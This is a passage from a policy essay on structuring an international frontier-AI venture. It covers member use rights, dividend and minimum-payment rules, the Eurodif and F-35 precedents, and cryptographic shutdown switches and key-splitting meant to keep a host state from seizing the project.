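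Canada ordered a review of its purchase of 88 F-35s in March 2025. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to consider other fighters, and in August Spain ruled out the F-35. But Denmark, which had the most direct quarrel with Washington, announced in October that it would buy 16 more. Turkey has ordered 20 Eurofighters and is developing its own fighter, yet it is still trying to return to the F-35 programme after more than seven years of exclusion. Governments seem willing to accept considerable dependence when the alternatives are worse or years away, and the same would probably be true of frontier AI.

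### Cutting off access to a model

A host could cut off an AI partner much faster than an F-35 partner. An air force can fly its jets until parts run out, but a state that uses a model over the internet loses access as soon as the host closes its account.

Anthropic limited a preview of its Mythos model to about 200 organisations, including the American government, because the model could find large numbers of software flaws. It then released a version with safeguards to the public, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw access, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

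The US order covered all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off, while some early testers, such as the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview. Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order for more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Anthropic's own access tiers could not protect foreign customers from the US government. A member's right to use a joint model would therefore have to bind the host state as well as the developer.

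### Use rights for an AI project

The table sets six use rights, roughly from weakest to strongest, against the three classes of state in Forethought's plan.

| Use right | What a state can do | Founders | Other member states | Non-members in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid access | Buy use of the model over the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes, with restrictions |
| Guaranteed capacity | Use a reserved amount of computing, even when demand is high | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
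| Early access | Use a model before its general release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Right to fine-tune | Train the model further on its own data | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Locally hosted model | Run the model in a data centre on its territory | Host the project's data centres, with no stated right to run the model for themselves | No | No |
| Custody of weights | Hold the file that makes up the model | One encrypted part each, if feasible | No | No |

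Paying members therefore get hardly more use of the model than outsiders do, but a drafter could give them something extra through the four middle rights.

**Guaranteed capacity** is the easiest to tie to a share, because the project can measure and divide it. Suppose 40 members share a million chips for running the model. If the project divided the chips by payment alone, a member that paid 0.1 per cent of the cost would get 1,000 chips and one that paid 20 per cent would get 200,000. If it instead split a tenth of the chips equally and the rest by payment, the small member would get 3,400 and the large one 182,500, which more than triples the small member's capacity and cuts the large member's by less than a tenth.

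Early access should probably not depend on payment. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, so a government that waits three months might learn about flaws in its hospitals' computers only after another member has exploited them. All members could get new models for defensive work on the same day, and larger contributors could get more computing time.

Fine-tuning resembles the partners' right to edit the F-35's mission data. A health ministry could adapt the model to its own language and records without seeing the weights, because the training would run on the project's machines. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo much of the safety training of a leading commercial model. The project would have to test each adapted version before the member used it, so the member's right to fine-tune would depend on the testers.

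A locally hosted model offers the best protection against a sudden cut-off, provided that the host cannot switch it off remotely. Without upgrades, this protection weakens over time because the member keeps only the model it has. Free models trail the leading ones by somewhat more than six months, so within a year that model might be no better than a free download. Local hosting also makes theft of the weights more likely.

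A founder that holds only an encrypted part of the weights, as in Forethought's plan, cannot run the model. A founder with full custody of the weights could run it but could also remove the safeguards, so few projects could offer full custody to more than a handful of close allies.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States announced new initiatives in June 2026 to expand the group's AI work. Pax Silica's founding declaration of December 2025 sets out shared aims, and some governments attended the first meeting without signing it. This distinction between signatories and guests is not comparable to the F-35's partner levels, because the declaration does not tie payments to votes, staff posts or access to models.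 The United States may well treat some members better than others in practice, but without a published scale, a member could not easily tell what it was entitled to or what a larger contribution would buy.

### Whether to grade members

Partner levels can help a project start quickly. Each F-35 partner signed its own supplement to a common agreement, so the United States could settle terms with Britain in January 2001 and continue negotiating with the others. Canada signed in February 2002 (Garamone 2002, *Canada Joins Joint Strike Fighter Effort*). Levels also let the host restrict its most sensitive knowledge to a few countries, and they let small states join. Norway got a seat in the programme for $125 million, which would not have bought it a meaningful share of a $33 billion venture.

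However, partner levels can cause resentment. Small states would see larger ones get better terms for a technology that affects all of them, and if levels depended on payment, poor countries would be at the bottom however exposed they were to the technology's effects. The F-35 programme suggests that dependence on the host is the more serious problem, since even the highest level did not remove it. A government could pay for a senior level in an AI project and still rely on the host for everything that keeps the system useful.

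Early members also have an interest in closing the upper levels to later applicants. This is partly justified in a fighter programme, because a country that joins after the design is finished can no longer influence it. But an AI project keeps training new models, so a latecomer could contribute as much to the next one as a founder could. Keeping Japan at the customer level did the F-35 programme little harm, because Japan had no comparable fighter to buy instead, whereas a rich state excluded from an AI project's upper levels might spend the money it would have contributed on building a rival project.

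The treaty should therefore let any state that meets the security conditions move up a level by paying a published price. That price has to exceed what the founders paid, or states will wait until the project has succeeded. If the founders paid $10 billion for a level when they thought the project had a one in four chance of success, a fair price after success would be about $40 billion, plus interest. Fixing the pricing method in advance would stop the founders from raising the price until nobody could afford it.

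## Dividends when returns may be vast or nil

A state that pays to join an AI project, or closes its own programme in return for a share, may wait many years for its first dividend. Dividends come from what is left after the venture pays its costs, and a frontier developer's largest cost, computing, tends to grow with its sales.

### Revenue without dividends

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That left an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The net loss was much larger, mostly because of an accounting charge. A state entitled to 1 per cent of operating profit would have earned at most $10 million in the second quarter and nothing in the third.

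Part of the loss may be temporary. Anthropic blames it mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But its long contracts commit it to spending $895 billion over roughly two decades, equal to thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments. OpenAI was further from a profit in 2025, when it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

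Even a profitable developer may prefer to keep its money rather than pay dividends. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, yet in November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling stock, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Google's parent company made large profits for most of the twenty years after it listed, but paid no dividend until 2024.

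### Capital calls and members that cannot pay

A venture owned by states would probably raise much of its money through capital calls, which require members to pay in more, usually in proportion to their shares. Suppose the venture is worth $500 billion and calls for $250 billion. A member with 1 per cent owes $2.5 billion. If it can't pay and the others buy its part of the new shares at full value, its holding falls to 0.67 per cent. If it misses four calls of this relative size, its holding falls to 0.2 per cent. That is still worth $5 billion, but the member has lost four-fifths of its claim on any later windfall.

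The price of the new shares matters as much as the size of the capital call. Nobody knows what a loss-making AI venture is worth, and the members that can afford to pay may also control the board that sets the price. If a venture worth $500 billion calls for $250 billion, but the board values it at only $250 billion before the call, it issues as many new shares as already exist. A member that held 1 per cent and cannot pay then holds 0.5 per cent of a venture worth $750 billion. Its stake has lost a quarter of its value, falling from $5 billion to $3.75 billion, and the other members gain the difference. An independent valuation would limit this loss, though it would also be a guess.

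The other members could instead lend the poor member its contribution and recover the loan from its dividends. Ghana's mining law offers a more generous model. It gives the state a free "carried" interest of 10 per cent in each mine, for which the company supplies the capital. This interest pays nothing until the mine declares a dividend, so Ghana also charges a royalty on sales, which is due whether or not the mine makes a profit. A royalty of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have come to $17 million, when a claim to 1 per cent of its operating profit was worth nothing. But a royalty adds to the venture's losses in bad years, and the paying members have to cover them.

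### A 1 per cent share under four rules

Suppose paying members have put in $500 billion and hold 90 per cent of a venture. Ten states that stopped building frontier AI hold 1 per cent each, and later capital calls cannot reduce their percentages. In a bad year the venture loses $20 billion, which the paying members cover. In a steady year it earns $50 billion, a 10 per cent return on the capital. In an extraordinary year it earns $6 trillion, about 5 per cent of world output. The venture distributes whatever it earns, under one of four rules:

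- Ordinary dividend: each compensated state receives 1 per cent of the profit.
- Fixed minimum: each compensated state receives $300 million or half of 1 per cent of the profit, whichever is larger.
- Preferred return and split: the paying members first receive 8 per cent on their capital, or $40 billion. They take 80 per cent of the rest, and the ten compensated states share the other 20 per cent equally.
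- Rising public share: a fund for all countries receives 20 per cent of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and half of everything above that. It divides the money by population, and the shareholders divide what remains by holding.

The table gives the yearly payment to one compensated state with 0.1 per cent of the world's people.

| Rule | Loss of $20 billion | Profit of $50 billion | Profit of $6 trillion | Who bears a loss |
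|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dividend | 0 | $500 million | $60 billion | Paying members; the state misses a dividend |
| Fixed minimum | $300 million | $300 million | $30 billion | Paying members, who also owe the minimum |
| Preferred return and split | 0 | $200 million | $119 billion | Paying members, then the state if arrears carry forward |
| Rising public share | 0 | $500 million | $36 billion | Paying members; the state misses a dividend |

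With a preferred return, the rule for missed payments can matter more than the percentages. If the paying members can carry forward the $40 billion they missed in the bad year, they take the whole profit in each of the next four steady years, and the compensated state gets nothing until the fifth. Private investors often insist on carrying missed payments forward. A state negotiating this rule should try to have missed payments lapse, as they did for the shareholders of the Franco-Belgian power station at Chooz.

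How much a state receives from the rising public share depends heavily on its population. In the extraordinary year, the fund takes $2.68 trillion, and the state in the table gets only $2.7 billion of it, on top of $33.2 billion as a shareholder. A state with the same holding and 3 per cent of the world's people, roughly Nigeria's share, would receive about $114 billion in all, nearly twice its ordinary dividend.

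### The case for a smaller, surer payment

If the state puts the chance of a bad year at 60 per cent, a steady one at 39 and an extraordinary one at 1, the ordinary dividend is worth $795 million a year on average and the fixed minimum $597 million. By this measure, choosing the fixed minimum means giving up a quarter of the average payment for certainty. The preferred return has the highest average, at $1.27 billion.

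But three-quarters of the ordinary dividend's average value comes from the 1 per cent chance of an extraordinary year, and nobody can estimate that chance well. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, and the difference is added to the chance of a bad year, the ordinary dividend averages about $255 million and the minimum about $330 million, so the safer rule also has the higher average.

A finance ministry also cannot pay teachers with a small chance of $60 billion, and few banks would lend against it. Yearly payments would give a state that has closed its AI programme a continuing reason to keep it closed, because the payments would stop if it started building again. A state that expects no dividend for a decade loses almost nothing by breaking its promise early.

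The minimum should not replace the profit share altogether, because $300 million would be poor compensation if AI had displaced much of a country's workforce and made the venture's other owners very rich. A fixed sum would also shrink relative to the world economy if AI made it grow quickly. The founders could instead set the minimum as a fraction of world output, so that it would rise without another negotiation.

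### Who guarantees the minimum

A venture that is losing money can make a minimum payment only out of its capital or by borrowing. If it fails, the compensated states become creditors of an organisation with obsolete chips. The value of a promised minimum therefore depends on who guarantees it.

The paying members could each guarantee part of the dividends, but then one default would reduce every payment. If they guaranteed the whole amount jointly, the richest member would carry most of the risk and would probably ask for more control over spending in return. Either way, national legislatures may have to approve the money every year, and the IMF's members have waited years for one legislature to act.

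Money set aside at the start would be safer. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a reserve of $7.5 billion pays one state $300 million a year indefinitely. Covering ten states takes $75 billion, or 15 per cent of the capital in the example, which the venture then cannot spend on chips. Promising the payments for only twenty years lowers the reserve to about $41 billion. That is still a lot for a project short of capital, so the founders might reasonably offer a lower minimum with full backing, which a poor state would probably do well to accept.

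### Other uses for the money

Members that receive dividends have to compete with other groups for the same revenue. The managers will want more chips. The safety staff will want more tests, which bring in no revenue. Some governments will want cheap models for their hospitals and firms, and others will want free access for poor countries.

Low prices can be worth more than profits to a member that mainly uses the models. Suppose the venture has sales of $200 billion and profits of $50 billion. A member owns 1 per cent of the venture, and its firms and ministries make 2 per cent of the purchases, or $4 billion. If the venture cuts prices by a quarter and sells the same amount, the profit disappears. The member loses a dividend of $500 million but saves $1 billion. A compensated state that also owns 1 per cent but makes only 0.3 per cent of the purchases loses the same dividend and saves only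 $150 million. A member breaks even when its share of use equals its share of profits, and Intelsat's rules kept every member close to that point.

Price cuts also help customers outside the venture. If non-members make 40 per cent of the purchases in the example, they receive $20 billion of the $50 billion that the owners give up. That could be a sensible way to benefit countries with no share, but the owners who paid for the data centres may object to the cost.

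Competition may settle the question without a vote. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, slightly more than its operating loss, according to Nolan. The cuts may have increased use, so the company might not have broken even without them. Bostrom expects that competition among several AGI companies could remove a substantial part of the profits a monopoly would have kept. A share of profits would then be a poor way to spread the gains from AI, since most of those gains would go to users.

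If the venture funded safety work from profits, there would be no money for it in a bad year, which may be when managers are most tempted to hurry. The charter could instead reserve a percentage of all spending for safety, whether or not the venture makes a profit.

It could also require the venture to pay out, say, half of its profits once it holds enough cash for the next year's commitments. Wealthier members might object that they would have to return the dividends through the next capital call. The payout makes little difference to them, but it turns a poor member's paper claim into cash that can cover at least part of the call.

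### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI first took large-scale private investment in 2019, it capped its initial investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to its non-profit parent. Later investors were to have lower caps. This arrangement resembled the preferred return in the example, but with an extremely high preference.

The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, enough to multiply it sixfold in a decade. In October 2025, before the cap had applied to anyone, OpenAI changed to ordinary stock without one. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had argued that the cap suited a world with one dominant AGI project and made less sense with many. Funding was also a reason, because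 the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion round conditional on the change.

The non-profit may not have lost by the exchange. If investors had put in $10 billion, all with a hundredfold cap, they would have taken the first $1 trillion of returns and the non-profit everything after that. With 26 per cent of all returns instead, the non-profit does better unless the total exceeds about $1.35 trillion. It gave up most of the returns from an extraordinary outcome for a larger share of ordinary ones, as a compensated state might. But in this case the public had been told that the cap was there for the extraordinary outcome. A venture that must keep raising money will face the same pressure to relax its limits, so a treaty should let members change a public share only with the consent of those who benefit from it.

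### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another rule in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), under which a company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of the portion between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

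This schedule yields about $974 billion, or 16 per cent, of the $6 trillion profit in the example, and nothing in a steady year. Most companies think they will never earn so much, so the promise costs them little today and can win goodwill from governments and employees. O'Keefe and colleagues count on this to persuade companies to sign early.

The schedule raises much less if several companies share the windfall. Ten companies that each earned $600 billion would together give only $48 billion, although their combined profit would also be $6 trillion. A single joint project avoids that problem as long as its profits stay in one set of accounts. If the project licensed its models cheaply to members' own companies, the profits would appear in those companies' accounts, and the clause would have to cover them too.

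### Resource funds in Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska have long turned irregular income into regular payments. Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund that invests only abroad. Since 2017 its governments have aimed to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year on average, which is roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation. The money goes into the national budget. Alaska places at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a permanent fund, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from the returns.

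A state with 1 per cent of the AI venture could use Norway's method. If it received $60 billion in one extraordinary year and invested it elsewhere, it could spend $1.8 billion a year, six times the minimum in the example, without running the fund down. The members could also save in a common fund in good years to guarantee the minimum. But neither method helps in the early years, because both depend on dividends already received.

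Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend shows how weak a promised payout can be. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the statutory formula did not bind the government without an appropriation. The fund's principal was safer because the state constitution protects it. Members of an AI venture should therefore put their payout formula in the treaty, where a budget vote can't override it.

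### American proposals for public stakes in 2026

US politicians and companies have been debating a domestic version of the same idea. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to American households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's paper also argued that access to AI should be treated as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity, The Decoder reports. The two aims conflict if universal access requires prices low enough to reduce the fund's returns.

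President Trump confirmed in early June that his administration was considering stakes in AI companies. Under the plan then under discussion, OpenAI would donate shares. By July the proposed stake was 5 per cent, and the talks were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would.

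Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June would go much further, imposing a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, a threshold reported by Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Altman met Sanders that month and supported public ownership in principle but not at 50 per cent.

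The two plans would pay Americans very different amounts. If OpenAI reached the $1 trillion valuation it was seeking, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion, and a yearly payout of 5 per cent would give each American about $7. Sanders's fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion and pay more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion a year to all their shareholders to cover that payment, and Anthropic is roughly breaking even. If they distributed less, the fund would have to sell shares to pay the dividend.

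Sanders's office adds that if the companies lost value, they, not the government, would bear the losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the stock. But households' payments would fall, and a family that had come to rely on $1,000 a year would feel that as a loss.

Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies' motive may be insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. One difference is that those governments sell a resource and spread the proceeds over many investments, while an AI fund would keep its money in the industry that produced it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public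 stakes for their civic benefits.

Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of a model. The members of a joint project would have a larger conflict of the same kind. If a release were expected to add $1 trillion to profits, a country with 52 per cent of the profit rights would gain $520 billion by approving it. This is a strong reason to give some votes on safety to states with little or no claim on the profits.

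These talks had not produced a public stake by October, when Cameron still described the wealth fund as an idea under discussion. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market listing in November.

All these plans would pay Americans. Sanders justifies his by saying that AI rests on the "collective knowledge of humanity". If his fund divided its $350 billion a year among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. Foreign shareholders would help pay for the American dividend. A state that owned 1 per cent of an affected company would own 0.5 per cent after the tax, and its citizens would receive nothing from the fund.

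## Whether a share can be trusted once the project succeeds

A payout rule helps a compensated state only if the other members still follow it when the money arrives. The state closes its programme at the start, but the host has to honour the share years later, when it may no longer need partners.

In the venture of four states, Norland hosts the data centres and holds half the profit rights. Suppose Estia pays in $40 billion a year during construction, while the venture earns nothing. If Norland cancelled the other shares then, it would gain no profit and lose Estia's $40 billion a year. Once the venture earns $400 billion a year and pays for its own growth, cancelling them would bring Norland another $200 billion a year. Its partners could then hold it to the bargain only by threatening a loss larger than that gain.

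Raymond Vernon called a similar shift the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government offers a mining company generous terms, then revises them once the company has built a mine it cannot move. In June 2025, for example, Niger announced that it would take over a uranium mine it had owned jointly with Orano since 1968. A mining company can at least make its next investment elsewhere. Varra can threaten to restart its AI programme, but the threat weakens each year that its researchers work on something else.

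### How a share loses its value

Suppose the venture earns $100 billion in a year, so that Varra expects $10 billion for its tenth.

| Measure | What happens | What Varra receives |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Norland takes the data centres and models | Nothing, or whatever compensation Norland chooses |
| Special tax | Norland taxes the profits at 40 per cent | $6 billion |
| Dilution | The board doubles the number of shares and gives the new ones to Norland and Estia | $5 billion |
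| Contractor fees | The company that runs the models overcharges by $30 billion | $7 billion |
| Export ban | Norland forbids foreigners to use the models | At most $10 billion, and no access |
| Expulsion | The others end Varra's membership, as the United States did with Turkey in the F-35 programme | Nothing further |

Taxes and fees are probably the hardest to challenge, because every government taxes companies and every venture pays contractors. Norland gains from both. The tax brings in $40 billion and reduces its dividends by $20 billion. If the contractor is a Norland company, the overcharge gives the company $30 billion and reduces the government's dividends by $15 billion.

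Bostrom acknowledges that the company in his model would pay taxes mainly to its home country, which gives other states a reason to prefer a treaty organisation. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to transfer intellectual property to a private company, but not to set the contractor's fee.

### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Iran once owned part of a strategic plant in another country. The company Eurodif was founded in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Its first partners were France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and Sweden sold its 10 per cent share to Iran in 1974, according to *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025).

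Iran held its stake in Eurodif indirectly, by owning 40 per cent of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. The French state company Cogema owned the rest of Sofidif and another 36.53 per cent of Eurodif directly, as Genton (1980) explains in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate. If Cogema's majority decided how Sofidif voted, France controlled 61.5 per cent of Eurodif's votes and Iran controlled none.

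In February 1975 Iran also agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. The French Court of Cassation's judgment in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) records that Iran's tenth of the capital entitled it to a tenth of the enriched uranium. At full capacity the plant could supply about a hundred reactors, so Iran's share would have fuelled about ten. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

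France gained a good deal from hosting the plant. According to Genton, French companies won three-quarters of the orders for it, and the enrichment technology was easier to keep secret in France. The other owners took the political risk of depending on another country for their fuel, which Genton says France avoided by having the plant at home.

Iran broke the agreement first. It stopped paying its advances as a shareholder and its bills as a customer, and in June 1979 the new revolutionary government announced that it would abandon the nuclear programme and buy no more enriched uranium. Eurodif estimated its losses at more than 9 billion francs, then about $2 billion, and went to arbitration. In October 1979, at Eurodif's request, a Paris court froze the money that France owed Iran on the loan.

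Iran replied that a foreign state's funds were immune from seizure. An appeal court agreed in 1982, but the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and finally rejected Iran's case in March 1989. It held that a state cannot claim immunity for money it has committed to the commercial activity in dispute. A company under French control could therefore withhold repayment of a loan the French state had guaranteed.

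Meanwhile, the two governments were negotiating, and in October 1986 they agreed on partial repayment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986). Pro-Iranian militiamen who held French hostages in Lebanon had demanded repayment, though both governments denied any connection. The newspaper put France's claim for Eurodif's losses at $9 billion, but probably mistook francs for dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reports that Iran's news agency announced the first payment, of $330 million, that November.

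In May 1987 Iran's parliament agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). Arbitrators in a related case ordered Iran to pay three French companies $716 million for a cancelled power station, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991). France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, according to Arms Control Today. If that figure covers every payment, Iran earned about 3 per cent a year, while American prices rose by nearly 6 per cent.

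### What the stake delivered after 1991

By the time of the settlement, Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France maintained that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* had carried an unconfirmed report that France promised unrestricted uranium exports as part of a deal over the hostages. France didn't keep any such promise, because Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

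The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that Iran kept its shares but had no right to uranium or technology under the 1991 agreements. Iran was left with only the dividends, which a reporter put at €17 million to €18 million for 2006, a figure the ministry did not dispute. In February 2007 France applied new UN sanctions and stopped transferring the dividends to Iran. The plant stopped production in May 2012, according to the French nuclear regulator ASNR. Sofidif continued to exist, and Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* still lists Orano as the owner of 60 per cent of the company.

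Eurodif is weak evidence that hosts cheat faithful partners, because Iran defaulted first. It is better evidence that a partner's financial rights can outlast its right to the product. Iran recovered its loan after a long delay and received dividends for some years, but it never regained its claim to fuel. Nephew and Clawson report that Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as proof that they cannot rely on foreign enrichment alone. But those officials also seem to want to keep the option of building a nuclear weapon, so they might distrust a foreign supplier no matter what France had done.

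### Treaty guarantees and arbitration

A treaty can forbid special taxes, unfair dilution and seizure, and let an injured state take the host state to arbitration. If the injured state wins and the host refuses to pay, it can ask courts in other countries to seize the host's commercial property. Iran and Eurodif spent nearly ten years litigating over immunity, so the members of an AI venture should waive it in advance and name the accounts from which an award can be paid.

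France, Belgium and Spain signed a convention in March 1980 that exempted foreign public owners of Eurodif from French income tax on their holdings and let them take their dividends home. Iran was in default and had not joined. Even if it had joined, the convention probably would not have protected its dividends from the 2007 freeze, because obligations under the UN Charter override other treaties. An investment protection treaty that France and Iran signed in May 2003, recorded in the Journal officiel, did not prevent the freeze either. As host of an AI project, the United States could veto UN sanctions against itself, but most of its partners could not veto sanctions against them.

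Arbitrators also work slowly and cannot enforce their decisions. Orano won a decision against Niger in September 2025, but says a shipment of uranium later left the mine in breach of it. The Eurodif dispute lasted twelve years, while Forethought's draft treaty would expire within five years of AGI. Even a prompt award would give a state money, not the access to the models that it might have lost.

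### Assets abroad and private owners

Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and keeping intellectual property, including model weights, abroad so that the home government could not seize everything. Forethought would put half the project's computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States seized its half, the others could continue with theirs, provided they also had the weights and people who knew how to use them. But if the United States had copied the weights first, it would still have the whole model and half the chips, and it could buy more chips.

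Bostrom also relies on private shareholders to resist a seizure. He compares them to the prominent local families that multinational companies bring in as co-investors in countries with weak courts. Defence companies protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading factories across political districts. He expects AI companies to be more exposed, because they employ few people relative to their value and voters may blame them for lost jobs.

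Private owners offer even less protection against a measure aimed only at foreign states. If Norland cancelled Varra's one-tenth share without replacing it, every remaining owner's percentage would rise by a ninth, so domestic investors would have a financial reason to support it.

### A right to leave at a set price

The members could let a state sell its share back at a price fixed in advance if the host broke the agreement. Suppose Varra's price is $10 billion, but the venture is later worth $4 trillion and Varra's share $400 billion. Norland, the host, could then break the agreement and force Varra out for $10 billion. Basing the price on an independent valuation just before the breach would avoid that, but Varra would have to collect $400 billion from the government that had just broken the agreement. A reserve held abroad could guarantee a small payment, but hardly one of that size.

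Italy had to bargain for a partial exit from Eurodif. Its nuclear programme had fallen behind, so it no longer needed its quarter of the output. It refused to sign the 1980 convention until the partners agreed to cut its stake to 16.25 per cent.

A state that leaves an AI venture because of a breach should also be free to build its own models again. It could keep some staff and chips in reserve for this, but both would soon fall behind the frontier.

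### Shutdown switches

Bostrom proposes a switch that does not depend on the host's goodwill. M states each receive a secret cryptographic key, which they use to sign messages that they regularly send to data centres in the United States. The machines there can check each signature, but only the key's holder can produce it. The machines keep running only as long as they receive at least N valid messages.

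Suppose nine foreign states hold keys and the machines need messages from four of them to run (M = 9, N = 4). Stopping the machines then takes six states (M − N + 1), because if only five withhold their messages, the other four can keep the machines running. No state can stop the project alone, but the United States needs only four loyal partners to keep it running, and it could offer them part of the other five's shares.

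Forethought's plan gives the founders switches meant to guard against defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

The host's engineers can open the machines that would hold the switches, and a check in ordinary software would be easy to remove, so the chips themselves would have to stop working without the messages. The host could still copy the weights before the halt and run them on chips that have no switch. If the states sent messages once a week, the host might have several days to do this. A halt would also cut off the partners' own hospitals and companies, which makes the threat of one less believable.

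### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought would encrypt the model weights and let two-thirds of the founders decrypt them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to enforce such a rule mathematically. Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The designers draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each state one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two states can work out the line from their points and find the 7, but one state alone cannot, because a line through its point could cross the axis at any number.

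To require six of the nine founders, the designers would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the secret. The founders would need to split only a short key this way, since the encrypted weights can be stored anywhere.

Splitting the encryption key protects the weights in storage but not while the model is running. Some chips make copying harder by keeping data encrypted except inside the processor, but a host government with physical access and a domestic chip maker would have a good chance of defeating this protection. Splitting the key also wouldn't stop the staff from training another model.

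### Profit without power

Even a perfectly reliable dividend might be poor compensation. Suppose the host has a national income of $30 trillion and a rival has $20 trillion. A joint project adds $50 trillion a year, and the rival receives a generous 20 per cent of it. The rival's income rises by half to $30 trillion, but the host's rises to $70 trillion, so the rival's income falls from 67 to 43 per cent of the host's. The rival would need 40 per cent of the profits to keep its relative position.

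Military power would probably follow, as Bostrom accepts. AGI could plan operations, run drones and design weapons, and a large gap in economic growth would by itself widen the military gap. The host might also restrict sales of its best AI. The rival could then have plenty of money but be unable to buy what it needs to defend itself, while its income continued only as long as the host chose to pay.

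Bostrom notes that if AI made humanity astronomically rich, even a tiny holding could satisfy almost any ordinary want. But he adds that many people and governments care about their position relative to others, and no amount of wealth can put everyone ahead. Forethought's draft tries to offer more than money by promising states in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. That promise has the same weakness as the dividend, since a state would need it most when it had the least power to enforce it.

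### Rivals that own shares and keep building

Bostrom concedes that a state such as China might run its own AGI project even if it had invested heavily in an American one and was fairly confident that the United States would respect its property. He also thinks China might conceivably be more willing to close its programme for a joint intergovernmental project than for an American company. But he argues that a purely national American project would give rivals a stronger reason to race, because they would get no share of the profits and no shareholder votes.

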